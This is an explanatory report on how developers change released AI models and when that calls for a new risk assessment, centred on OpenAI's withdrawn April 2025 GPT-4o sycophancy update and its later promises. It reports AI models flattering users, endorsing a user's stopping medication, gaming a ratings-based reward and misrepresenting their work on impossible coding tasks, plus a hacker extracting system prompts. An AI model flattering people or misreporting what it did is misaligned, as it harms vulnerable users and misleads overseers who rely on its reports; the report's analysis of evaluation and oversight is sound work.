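# When does updating a released AI model call for a new risk assessment?

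## What can change in an AI model after its release?

Developers keep changing the large language models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini after releasing them. They retrain the models, rewrite the instructions that accompany every conversation, and release new versions under old names. GPT-4o, which OpenAI brought to ChatGPT in May 2024, received five major updates in its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about an update that had made the model flatter its users. Before releasing a new model, a company normally carries out a risk assessment, in which it tests the model and decides whether its risks are acceptable. Company policies, laws and public promises differ on which later changes require the developer to repeat that assessment.

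### The layers of a deployed model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI models from the systems built around them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A developer can change any of these parts, and the changes vary greatly in how much work they take and how likely users are to notice them.

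The base model underlies everything else. A developer makes it by pre-training, in which a network of simple connected units processes billions or trillions of examples while a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections. Those strengths, called the model's *weights*, determine how it responds. Pre-training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so developers have good reason to build many versions on one base model. A new base model is the easiest change to notice because it tends to arrive with a new name and a public launch.

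*Post-training* is the further training of a trained base model. It shapes the model's behaviour and can add capabilities. OpenAI describes two steps for ChatGPT. It first trains the base model on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and changing their relative importance changes the model's behaviour. Post-training produces new weights with far less computing power than pre-training. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have trained highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

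A developer can retrain a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did in October 2025 when it trained GPT-5 Instant, a fast model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress. Retraining can also have unwanted effects. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its model o4-mini after less than a week, according to its *Model Release Notes*, a public log of changes. OpenAI had intended to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring then detected an increase in flagged content. Users can learn from the log that a model has been updated, but not always which part of the system changed. In an entry of 16 March 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teaser phrases at the end of its answers, without stating whether the change came from new training or new instructions.

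Developers use *snapshots*, fixed versions of a model usually labelled with a date or number, to tell successive versions apart. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, used one snapshot of GPT-5.1, dated 13 November 2025, to rate all 28 of their test sets, so the rater stayed the same throughout. An *alias* is a model name, often ending in "latest", that the developer can point to a different snapshot. Two names in OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026, daybreak-red-latest and daybreak-blue-latest, end this way. A program that requests an alias may reach a different model from one day to the next even if its own code has not changed.

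The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Rewriting it is one of the quickest ways to change a released model, because the weights stay the same. When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, it edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, while restoring the previous model took around 24 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their influence than post-training. A single line can still make a model perform worse. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep its messages under a set number of words. It removed the line four days later, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic's *System prompts* page publishes one version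 of the core prompt for each current model, which applies in some chats with web search turned off. The company does not publish the versions for other chats, including those with search turned on.

Tools and memory determine what a model can act on and what information is available to it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) classes tools as affordances, meaning resources and opportunities for affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. The same model can get closer to the limit of its capabilities with some affordances than with others. Connecting a tool requires software and permissions but no further training of the model. Users often see changes to tools in the interface, as when OpenAI removed canvas, a workspace for writing and code, from two of its models in May 2026.

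Changes to memory are much harder to see. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic began deleting the model's older reasoning from Claude Code sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to save users money when they resumed. Because of a bug, the deletion repeated at every later turn. The model's weights did not change, but Claude Code had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness and odd decisions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

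Safety filters are programs that detect harmful requests or answers and block them. A developer can tighten or loosen them without changing the model, and can sell one model with two different sets of filters. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, as two configurations of one new model, which differ in their safeguards. According to the changelog of their system card, Anthropic revised its description of one safeguard after publication to reflect a version that hands the conversation over to a different model. Users can hardly tell from a refusal or an unexpected answer when a filter last changed.

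Computing effort is the amount of processing that a model spends on an answer. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning first, and longer reasoning generally gives better answers, so the default effort setting affects their quality. Changing it takes little more than a new value in the product's settings. OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026, saying that users preferred faster responses, and accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting as well. It corrected the error on 4 February and described the January change in a log entry of the same date. Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and restored it on 7 April after complaints. It had explained the change in a message inside the product, and users could choose a higher setting, though most kept the default. Fortune (2026) reported that April that Pro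 subscribers who used the desktop version of Claude could not choose a higher setting.

A developer can change at will the rules that decide which model answers a question. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the question's type and difficulty. Once users reached their usage limit, smaller versions took over. Fortune (2025) found that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. In October 2025, OpenAI began to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of its reasoning models. OpenAI later removed the router for free users and those on the $5 subscription, a change that The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* describes as quiet. Routing can also change without a decision by the developer or a release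 date, since OpenAI trained the GPT-5 router continuously on signals such as users switching models.

### What a launch assessment examines

Large developers publish a *safety framework*, a policy on how they test models for severe risks and what they do when a model becomes dangerous enough. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Developers also publish each model's test results and limitations in a *system card*, or *model card*.

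The card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, contains a typical developer's conclusion. Anthropic (2026) examined whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons or automate AI research, and whether it might act against human intentions where the stakes are high. It concluded that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the company's most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risks from deploying it remained low "given our current mitigations". This conclusion depends on the safeguards in place that May and on a *baseline*, the earlier version against which a developer judges how much has changed. If Anthropic retrained Opus 4.8 or loosened the safeguards, the conclusion might well remain true, but it would have less support.

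Even at launch, the tested model can differ from the deployed one. According to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance in its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by sampling 1,000 transcripts from a mixture of versions that included the final one and two partly trained snapshots. OpenAI ran many of its safety tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, without the public product's protective filters, to check the underlying model. Those results still apply if the filters change, but a change to the model's weights calls for new evidence. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also cautions that scores it published at earlier launches apply to the versions it evaluated then, and that later versions of the same models may score differently.

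Developers often argue that safety results for one version of a model apply to another because the weights are the same. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations for GPT-5 Thinking Pro, a setting that uses more computing power on each question, because it regarded the results for the ordinary setting as "strong proxies". It also referred readers to the o3 system card for o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer. Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well behaved as Mythos 5, since both are the same underlying model.

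This inference is sensible for how the model tends to behave but shakier for what it can do, because Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during use. OpenAI reported when it announced o3-pro that expert reviewers preferred its answers to o3's in every category they tested. If longer thinking makes the model noticeably better at science, it could also improve the dangerous capabilities that safety frameworks cover, and only a test would show by how much.

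### Capability and propensity

A model's *capabilities* are what it can do when someone tries to get it to, and its *propensities* are what it tends to do unprompted. For example, a chatbot shown a household budget may be capable of finding a mistake in the sums but tend to congratulate the user on a well-organised budget instead of pointing the mistake out. Improving its arithmetic would not fix that tendency. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared systems with similar capabilities and found that differences in propensity still led to predictable differences in performance.

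The distinction between capability and propensity matters for updates because safety frameworks focus on capability. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a system that reaches its "High" level of capability. An update can make a chatbot more eager to please without bringing it closer to that level. Romero and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for AI, by contrast, encourages developers to consider propensities as well.

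A *reassessment trigger* is a condition under which a developer must carry out a new risk assessment, such as a certain amount of additional training or a certain rise in test scores. The choice of condition determines which kinds of change count. Giving a model a new tool or more thinking time would not meet a trigger that measures only additional training, and changing its personality would not meet one that measures only capability.

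### Testing again, publishing and telling users

Even where a trigger applies, it does not specify what the developer owes or to whom. The developer might have to test the model again, publish the result, or tell users that something changed, and it can do any one of these without the others.

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI ran safety tests on its ChatGPT updates before launch, but it checked only "potentially frontier models" for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It published system cards describing its safety testing only for "big new launches". It expected that April's GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so it did not proactively announce it. Anthropic tested the lower effort setting in Claude Code internally and told users about the setting at the time, but it did not publicly describe the test results until late April, after weeks of complaints.

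A *silent update* is a change that users are not told about when it happens. People outside the company then have little evidence of the change except the model's answers, which vary even without an update. Even Anthropic, which had a full record of its own changes, at first found it hard to distinguish complaints about Claude Code from normal variation in user feedback when it began investigating them in early March.

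## What went wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 praised users and agreed with them almost regardless of what they said, which researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, and on 2 May a much fuller account of how it had trained and reviewed the update. New York Times reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), mostly matches the company's account but differs on what its testers had noticed.

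### Rollout and rollback

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. On Friday, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI shared no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). By Saturday, Altman had admitted that GPT-4o "glazes too much", slang for praising excessively, and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

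Meanwhile, users were posting screenshots of ChatGPT's replies. When one user described stopping their medication and going on a spiritual awakening journey, ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey" (CNN, 2025). Gerken reported for the BBC that OpenAI declined to comment on this case (*Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*). When another user described a joke business that would sell excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it (VentureBeat, 2025).

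Such screenshots are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT answered in this way. People share the strangest replies, and some users were deliberately telling it absurd stories, such as having sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. A Fortune reporter's experience is stronger evidence because the request was ordinary. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking for feedback on ideas for an outline, which ChatGPT called "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". OpenAI confirmed the general pattern, and added in its account of 2 May that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even an uncommon fault would have reached many of them.

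OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, spreading the change across about a day to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day.

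### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI calls its regular changes to the models in ChatGPT "mainline updates", and each one involves new post-training. Researchers often develop many small adjustments to the training process, test them independently, and then combine them in a single model, which OpenAI evaluates for launch. The candidate adjustments for April included better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, hoping to improve it at science, coding and less tangible qualities such as intuition.

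One change in the update added a reward signal to the model's reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but may have contributed to the problem when combined with the others.

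A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone submits a weak business plan, and the reward signals score an honest comment two points higher than a flattering one, so training favours honesty. A new signal that adds one and a half points to the flattering comment's score would still leave the honest one ahead, and so would a different change of the same size. With both changes, the flattering comment leads by one point, and training pushes the model towards flattery. Testing either change alone would not have revealed this.

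Thumbs data may be especially prone to this problem. *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025), quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman as suggesting that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as happens in ChatGPT. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings and that GPT-4o learned too easily to score well on it, because reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to pursue the simplest one. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but it fits the company's description of one signal weakening another.

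It is less clear how new this use of ratings was. The developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had collected ratings for years but had apparently never used them this way before. In its explanation of 29 April, however, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models to follow their guidelines. The new part may have been using the ratings directly as a reward.

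ChatGPT's memory feature, which lets it use stored information about a user, may also have contributed. OpenAI found cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert points out that memory features are extremely hard to test because the developer would have to invent user profiles covering the whole range of normal use.

### What the launch review tested

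OpenAI ran several kinds of checks on the update before releasing it. One kind was offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions run without involving users. They cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI uses the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. The April update generally scored well, including on behaviour, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related subjects, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but had not yet made them part of the launch process.

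Sycophancy was a known risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document in which it describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that a model had to pass them before release. They mostly tested whether the model would help a malicious user do something harmful. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. OpenAI did not report that the April update failed any safety test, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the candidates that reached users in trials were among the highest scorers on safety.

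A model can pass tests like these and still flatter people. The user who stopped taking medication announced a decision rather than asking for advice or trying to extract dangerous information. A test built around direct questions about medicines could easily miss that situation.

OpenAI reserved its frontier-risk checks for potentially frontier models, and *red teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, for those models and for risky new products. It published no results from either for the April update. It had told users that its August 2024 update to GPT-4o was "not a new frontier-class model". Frontier-risk checks in April would have provided evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they would have done little to expose the flattery.

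In an *A/B test*, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used ChatGPT. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

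These tests were a poor safeguard against this fault. OpenAI had used thumbs ratings as a reward in training and then counted such ratings when it judged the result. A model trained to please raters should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI could also learn little from a small trial about how people's conversations with a chatbot develop over weeks, and it first explained the failure by saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

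The remaining check relied on human judgement. Before each launch, experienced OpenAI employees talk to the new model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that HH felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

Employees described a more specific concern to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off and was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This and OpenAI's account could both be accurate if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a finding of the formal tests. But the mistake was more serious if the employees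 are right, because managers then discounted a named fault that they were supposed to avoid under the Model Spec, rather than a vague unease.

### Why the user data prevailed

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' doubts justified holding back an update that had scored well and that trial users liked. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

In the blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the decision as a failure of the whole testing process. He would give the expert testers a veto, so that the company does not launch if they agree that something is wrong and nobody can explain it. He would also require a test for every behaviour that the Model Spec covers, and an effort to think of failures that no test yet covers.

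Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that a review like OpenAI's produces perhaps hundreds of signals, nearly all of which looked good in April. New models often feel strange in ways that can be hard to explain, and researchers are used to trusting measurements over gut feelings. A veto would probably delay some models whose oddities turn out to be harmless. That delay is reasonable when, by the employees' account, the testers can already name the fault.

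Commercial pressure may also have affected the decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the team behind it. Some well-respected people in AI suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the backlash. Lambert instead attributes the episode to errors in training and evaluation, and says that the people who train chatbots' behaviour at leading companies are not thinking about user retention at all. Even if he is right, a company that compares candidate models partly by how often users come back can select a flattering one that nobody set out to build.

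### The overnight patch and the leaked prompts

OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin announced the system prompt edit on X as a first fix, writing that the company had launched the update "with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. OpenAI published neither version of the prompt, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing both, and Willison put the two texts side by side.

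The older prompt told GPT-4o to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The replacement told it to engage "warmly yet honestly", be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Many readers thought the comparison showed that the older prompt had caused the sycophancy, and Willison initially described it that way. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge said the comparison showed exactly what OpenAI had changed to return the model to normal. OpenAI's first explanation left the question open, and on 30 April Willison wrote that, in the absence of a denial, he had decided to believe the prompt was the cause.

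OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about matching the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and Willison added a correction to his post. Other observers had reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. If so, it could not by itself explain a change that arrived with the update. The main cause was the new weights, and the prompt edit was a stopgap while OpenAI restored the old ones.

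The mistake is understandable, particularly since McLaughlin had blamed the system message. Outsiders can sometimes get a model to repeat its system message and then compare two versions word by word, but they could not inspect GPT-4o's weights or the reward signals used to train them. When a developer changes the system message and the weights at once, as OpenAI did, the part outsiders can see is likely to get too much of the credit or blame.

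OpenAI found that the patch quickly reduced much of the harm, but the company did not rely on it for long. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, argued that instructions cannot simply switch sycophancy off once training has embedded it in the weights. Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session reported by VentureBeat that system prompts were too blunt to produce subtle behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised a more worrying possibility with Goldman, that telling a model to stop flattering people may only teach it to avoid obvious flattery.

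### A change that OpenAI expected to be subtle

OpenAI did not proactively announce the update, but Altman posted about it and the company added an entry dated 25 April to its release notes. OpenAI wrote there that GPT-4o would be better at choosing when to save memories and at solving problems in science and mathematics. It also mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds", which were meant to make the model more proactive and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes. It did not mention the new reward signal, any known limitations, or that the model might be less willing to disagree with users. A week later, OpenAI conceded that its notes had contained too little information and promised to communicate about subtle updates as well.

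OpenAI had updated GPT-4o regularly before April 2025, logging updates in August, September and November 2024 and in January and March 2025. Their aims included more natural writing, more recent knowledge and cleaner code. In the August entry, OpenAI said that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not say exactly how the responses differed, because measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. OpenAI was therefore already relying on user preference eight months before that approach failed in April 2025.

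When a developer expects a change to be subtle, it is relying mostly on its own tests, and none of OpenAI's launch tests would have detected this change. A rule that required reassessment based on an update's expected size would have had the same weakness. Users noticed the problem within two days, but largely because the flattery was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, said people were discussing GPT-4o because it was very bad at being a sycophant, and predicted that later systems would be harder to catch.

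The version that OpenAI restored, which dated from late March and was known internally as GG, also had a problem. On 27 April, Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the model's personality too sycophantic, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI itself described the restored model's responses as "more balanced".

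GG was also the natural baseline for judging HH. Comparing the two could have shown that HH flattered people more, but not that GG already flattered them too much. A developer that compares each update only with the previous one can therefore approve a series of small changes whose total effect it would have rejected.

The more serious reports about ChatGPT also extend well beyond the few days when HH was available. In March 2025, Altman and other company leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not attribute these cases to the withdrawn update, and a count of cases cannot establish how far ChatGPT caused them. GPT-4o remained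 ChatGPT's default model until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users told it.

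## What did OpenAI promise to change, and what has it done?

When OpenAI explained the sycophancy failure on 2 May 2025, it listed six changes to how it would review and announce updates. It mentioned a seventh, adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, while describing what its reviews had missed. Some of these promises were much firmer than others. OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good, but it only planned an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model before launch, and only "in some cases". It wrote in one place that it would announce all updates, subtle or not, and in another that it would "try to".

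Outsiders can check some of this in OpenAI's public *ChatGPT release notes*, which cover the whole product, its *Model Release Notes*, which concentrate on the models, and its system cards, which give test results. In the table below, "partly kept" means that OpenAI did what it promised in some cases and apparently not in others. "Not shown" means that the public record is not enough to tell whether OpenAI kept the promise.

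| Promise of 2 May 2025 | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Approve model behaviour explicitly at each launch, and block launches over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality | Published tests of hallucination and deception for GPT-5, but no blocked launch in either log | Not shown |
| Add an opt-in alpha phase in some cases | Mentions of unnamed "early testers" | Not shown |
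| Give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing | One manual review of GPT-5's answers, which softened a poor score | Not shown |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Harder and more realistic test conversations, and a sycophancy measure in GPT-5's A/B tests | Kept |
| Better test whether models follow the Model Spec | New tests of deception and emotional reliance, with unclear coverage of the rest | Partly kept |
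| Announce updates, "subtle" or not, with known limitations | At least nine announced updates, one unannounced update to o4-mini, one change announced 25 days late, and few stated limitations | Partly kept |
| Add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process | Scores for GPT-5 and a reported check on its first update, but no results in the notes on later updates | Partly kept |

### Testing for sycophancy

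The strongest evidence that OpenAI changed its tests comes from the system card for GPT-5, launched in August 2025, which reports two measurements of sycophancy. In an offline test, OpenAI scored the models' answers to a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests of the fast model. It was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

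The second measurement fixes a weakness in the April review because it can detect when a model does well in A/B tests by flattering people.

The scores are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not explain what a score of 0.052 means for someone using ChatGPT, such as how many replies in a hundred would flatter them. It also gave no score for the update it had withdrawn in April, which would have shown whether the new test could detect the problem with that update.

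OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This is a sensible way to make a model less sycophantic, but it makes a good test result less informative. The thumbs ratings had a similar problem in April, when they were both a reward and part of the evidence for launch. If OpenAI used the same scoring method in training and testing, both would miss any kind of flattery that the method overlooks. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, describes making such obnoxious sycophancy subtler as a large improvement in the short term, but raises the longer-term concern that models will learn to flatter people without their noticing, which would be more dangerous. The sampled replies from real users are somewhat reassuring because they did not come from a fixed set of questions, but the scoring method would miss the same kinds of flattery in those replies too.

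On 15 August, eight days after launching GPT-5, OpenAI made the model's default personality warmer, with phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start", because users had complained that it was too reserved and professional. OpenAI reran its internal sycophancy tests and reported no increase compared with GPT-5's previous personality. This is close to what it had promised in May. It tested a small change, made in response to user preferences, for the sycophancy that such changes can cause, and announced the result. However, it did not publish the new score, so readers cannot tell whether "no increase" meant no change or a change too small to count.

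In the same announcement, OpenAI defined sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". In May, it had described sycophancy more broadly, including harms such as fuelling users' anger. OpenAI has not said which definition its scoring uses. A test for insincere flattery could easily miss a reply that calmly agrees with a frightening delusion, which is probably more harmful than flattery.

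In its first explanation of the April failure, OpenAI also promised to let users choose from several personalities, and it introduced four alongside GPT-5. Since December 2025 users have also been able to make ChatGPT more or less warm and enthusiastic. Sycophancy results for the default settings are less informative about how ChatGPT behaves when a user turns up the warmth.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default for another three months after making its promises, and published the model's score of 0.145 only on the day it began replacing the model. The delay follows from OpenAI's practice of comparing each new model with the latest version of the old one in its system cards. An updated model may therefore receive its first public score only when OpenAI needs a baseline for its successor.

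### Other behaviour tests and the Model Spec

OpenAI's other tests have become more realistic too. By August 2025, its models scored almost perfectly on its standard test for forbidden content, such as hate speech, so the test could no longer detect small differences between models. OpenAI introduced a harder test modelled on real conversations with several exchanges. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the GPT-5.5 card that followed describe further steps towards realism. The GPT-5.5 card describes estimating how often a model would produce forbidden content in ordinary use, based on a sample of messages from real traffic with identifying details removed. These are real improvements, but forbidden content was already the area that OpenAI tested best in April 2025.

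The evidence on hallucination and deception is more relevant, because OpenAI promised in May that such problems could block a launch. The GPT-5 card contains detailed results for both. GPT-5's fast model gave 44% fewer answers with at least one major factual error than GPT-4o. To test deception, OpenAI gave its reasoning models coding tasks that were impossible to finish. GPT-5's reasoning model misrepresented what it had done in 17% of answers, compared with 47% for its predecessor, o3.

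OpenAI had also promised better tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec, conceding that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own". It has since revised the Spec at least four times, according to its Model Release Notes, but revisions alone don't show that testing has improved. The best example of a revision accompanied by new tests came on 27 October 2025. OpenAI extended the Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a section that discourages emotional reliance on the chatbot. The same day, it published test results that included new evaluations for emotional reliance. In May, it had still been studying emotional reliance as a research project outside the launch process.

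In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how its models should respond when a user's question rests on a false or unsupported premise, where a sycophantic model is likely to go wrong. The announcement did not mention a test for this behavior.

### Whether behaviour can block a launch

OpenAI's most important promise was to approve each model's behaviour explicitly and to stop a launch if its testers had doubts, even if the measurements looked good. In April it had wrongly gone ahead with a launch in that situation. This promise is also the hardest to check, because companies rarely announce products they decided not to release. The logs do not record any launch that OpenAI stopped for this reason, but the new process could be working perfectly without outsiders seeing any sign of it.

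The GPT-5 launch offers some indirect evidence. The fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, and it did worse on tests of whether a model follows the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. OpenAI released it anyway and said it would follow up with improvements. Except possibly for reliability, these were not the behaviour problems OpenAI had listed in May, but the release shows that a statistically significant decline is not enough to stop a launch.

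For the sexual content, OpenAI's researchers read the answers themselves and concluded that they broke its policies only in minor ways. This may well have been the right judgement, but OpenAI had promised to let human judgement override a good score, and the GPT-5 card describes people using it to play down a bad one. The other public evidence about expert opinion is that more than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI improve GPT-5's responses to people in distress. That was valuable, but it is different from giving the company's own testers more weight in the final decision.

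There is similarly little evidence of an alpha phase. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, it cited feedback from "early testers" but did not explain who they were, whether they had volunteered, or whether their complaints could have delayed the release. OpenAI had promised an alpha phase only in some cases, so an outsider could hardly show that it had broken the promise.

OpenAI's withdrawal of an o4-mini update in June 2025 was a partial success at best. Its monitoring caught a rise in flagged content within a week, but the faulty update had already reached users, a month after the company promised to strengthen its checks before launch. OpenAI has not said whether the rise was related to the behaviours on its list.

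### How OpenAI has announced updates

The promise to announce even subtle updates is the easiest to check, and OpenAI has done a good deal to keep it. Ten days after making the promise, the company logged a small edit to GPT-4o's system prompt that helped the model call its image generator at the right moment. Between August 2025 and October 2026, it announced at least nine updates to models already in ChatGPT, including a warmer GPT-5 and a faster GPT-6 Pro. Some of these announcements covered minor changes, such as one to GPT-5.3 Instant's teaser phrases.

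Readers have to follow both logs to see all of this. For example, the 15 August change to GPT-5's personality appears only in the ChatGPT release notes, and the withdrawal of the o4-mini update appears only in the Model Release Notes. Neither log has an entry for the release of that update.

OpenAI was also late to disclose the January 2026 cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time, describing it 25 days later in the entry that reversed part of it. A thinking-time setting affects the quality of the answers, though changing it is arguably not an update to the model. In the same entry, OpenAI wrote that it adjusts these defaults "periodically".

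In both cases the public learned of a change because OpenAI had to undo part of it. An unannounced update that caused no trouble would probably have stayed unannounced, so there were at least two exceptions. The nine announcements show that OpenAI often discloses updates, but nobody outside the company knows how many updates it made.

OpenAI also promised to explain the known limitations of each update. It did this well at first. When it gave ChatGPT's voice mode more natural speech on 7 June 2025, it warned that the sound quality might occasionally drop and that users might sometimes hear noises resembling adverts, gibberish or background music. A week later it warned that improved web search might make answers longer. The later announcements of updates to its main text models describe how a model has become clearer, warmer or more reliable, but list no known limitations.

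The update of 3 October 2025, which trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, received the fullest public assessment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced responses falling short of the company's standards by 65–80%. For its baseline safety tests, OpenAI compared the October version with the one from 15 August. This is a useful precedent because comparing an update with the previous version tests the change that users experience. However, OpenAI published the addendum 24 days after the update, too late to warn the public in advance.

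OpenAI announced seven of the nine updates after that one, and none of those announcements mentions a system card, an addendum or a sycophancy result. This does not prove that OpenAI skipped the tests, because the October announcement did not mention an addendum either. But OpenAI can publish much more about a launch than about an update. When GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model on 5 May 2026, it had its own system card, which reported tests of the model without the product's outer safeguards. OpenAI changed the model's style and pacing on 28 May, and on 24 June it changed how the model responds when users push back on an answer. It described each change in a few paragraphs.

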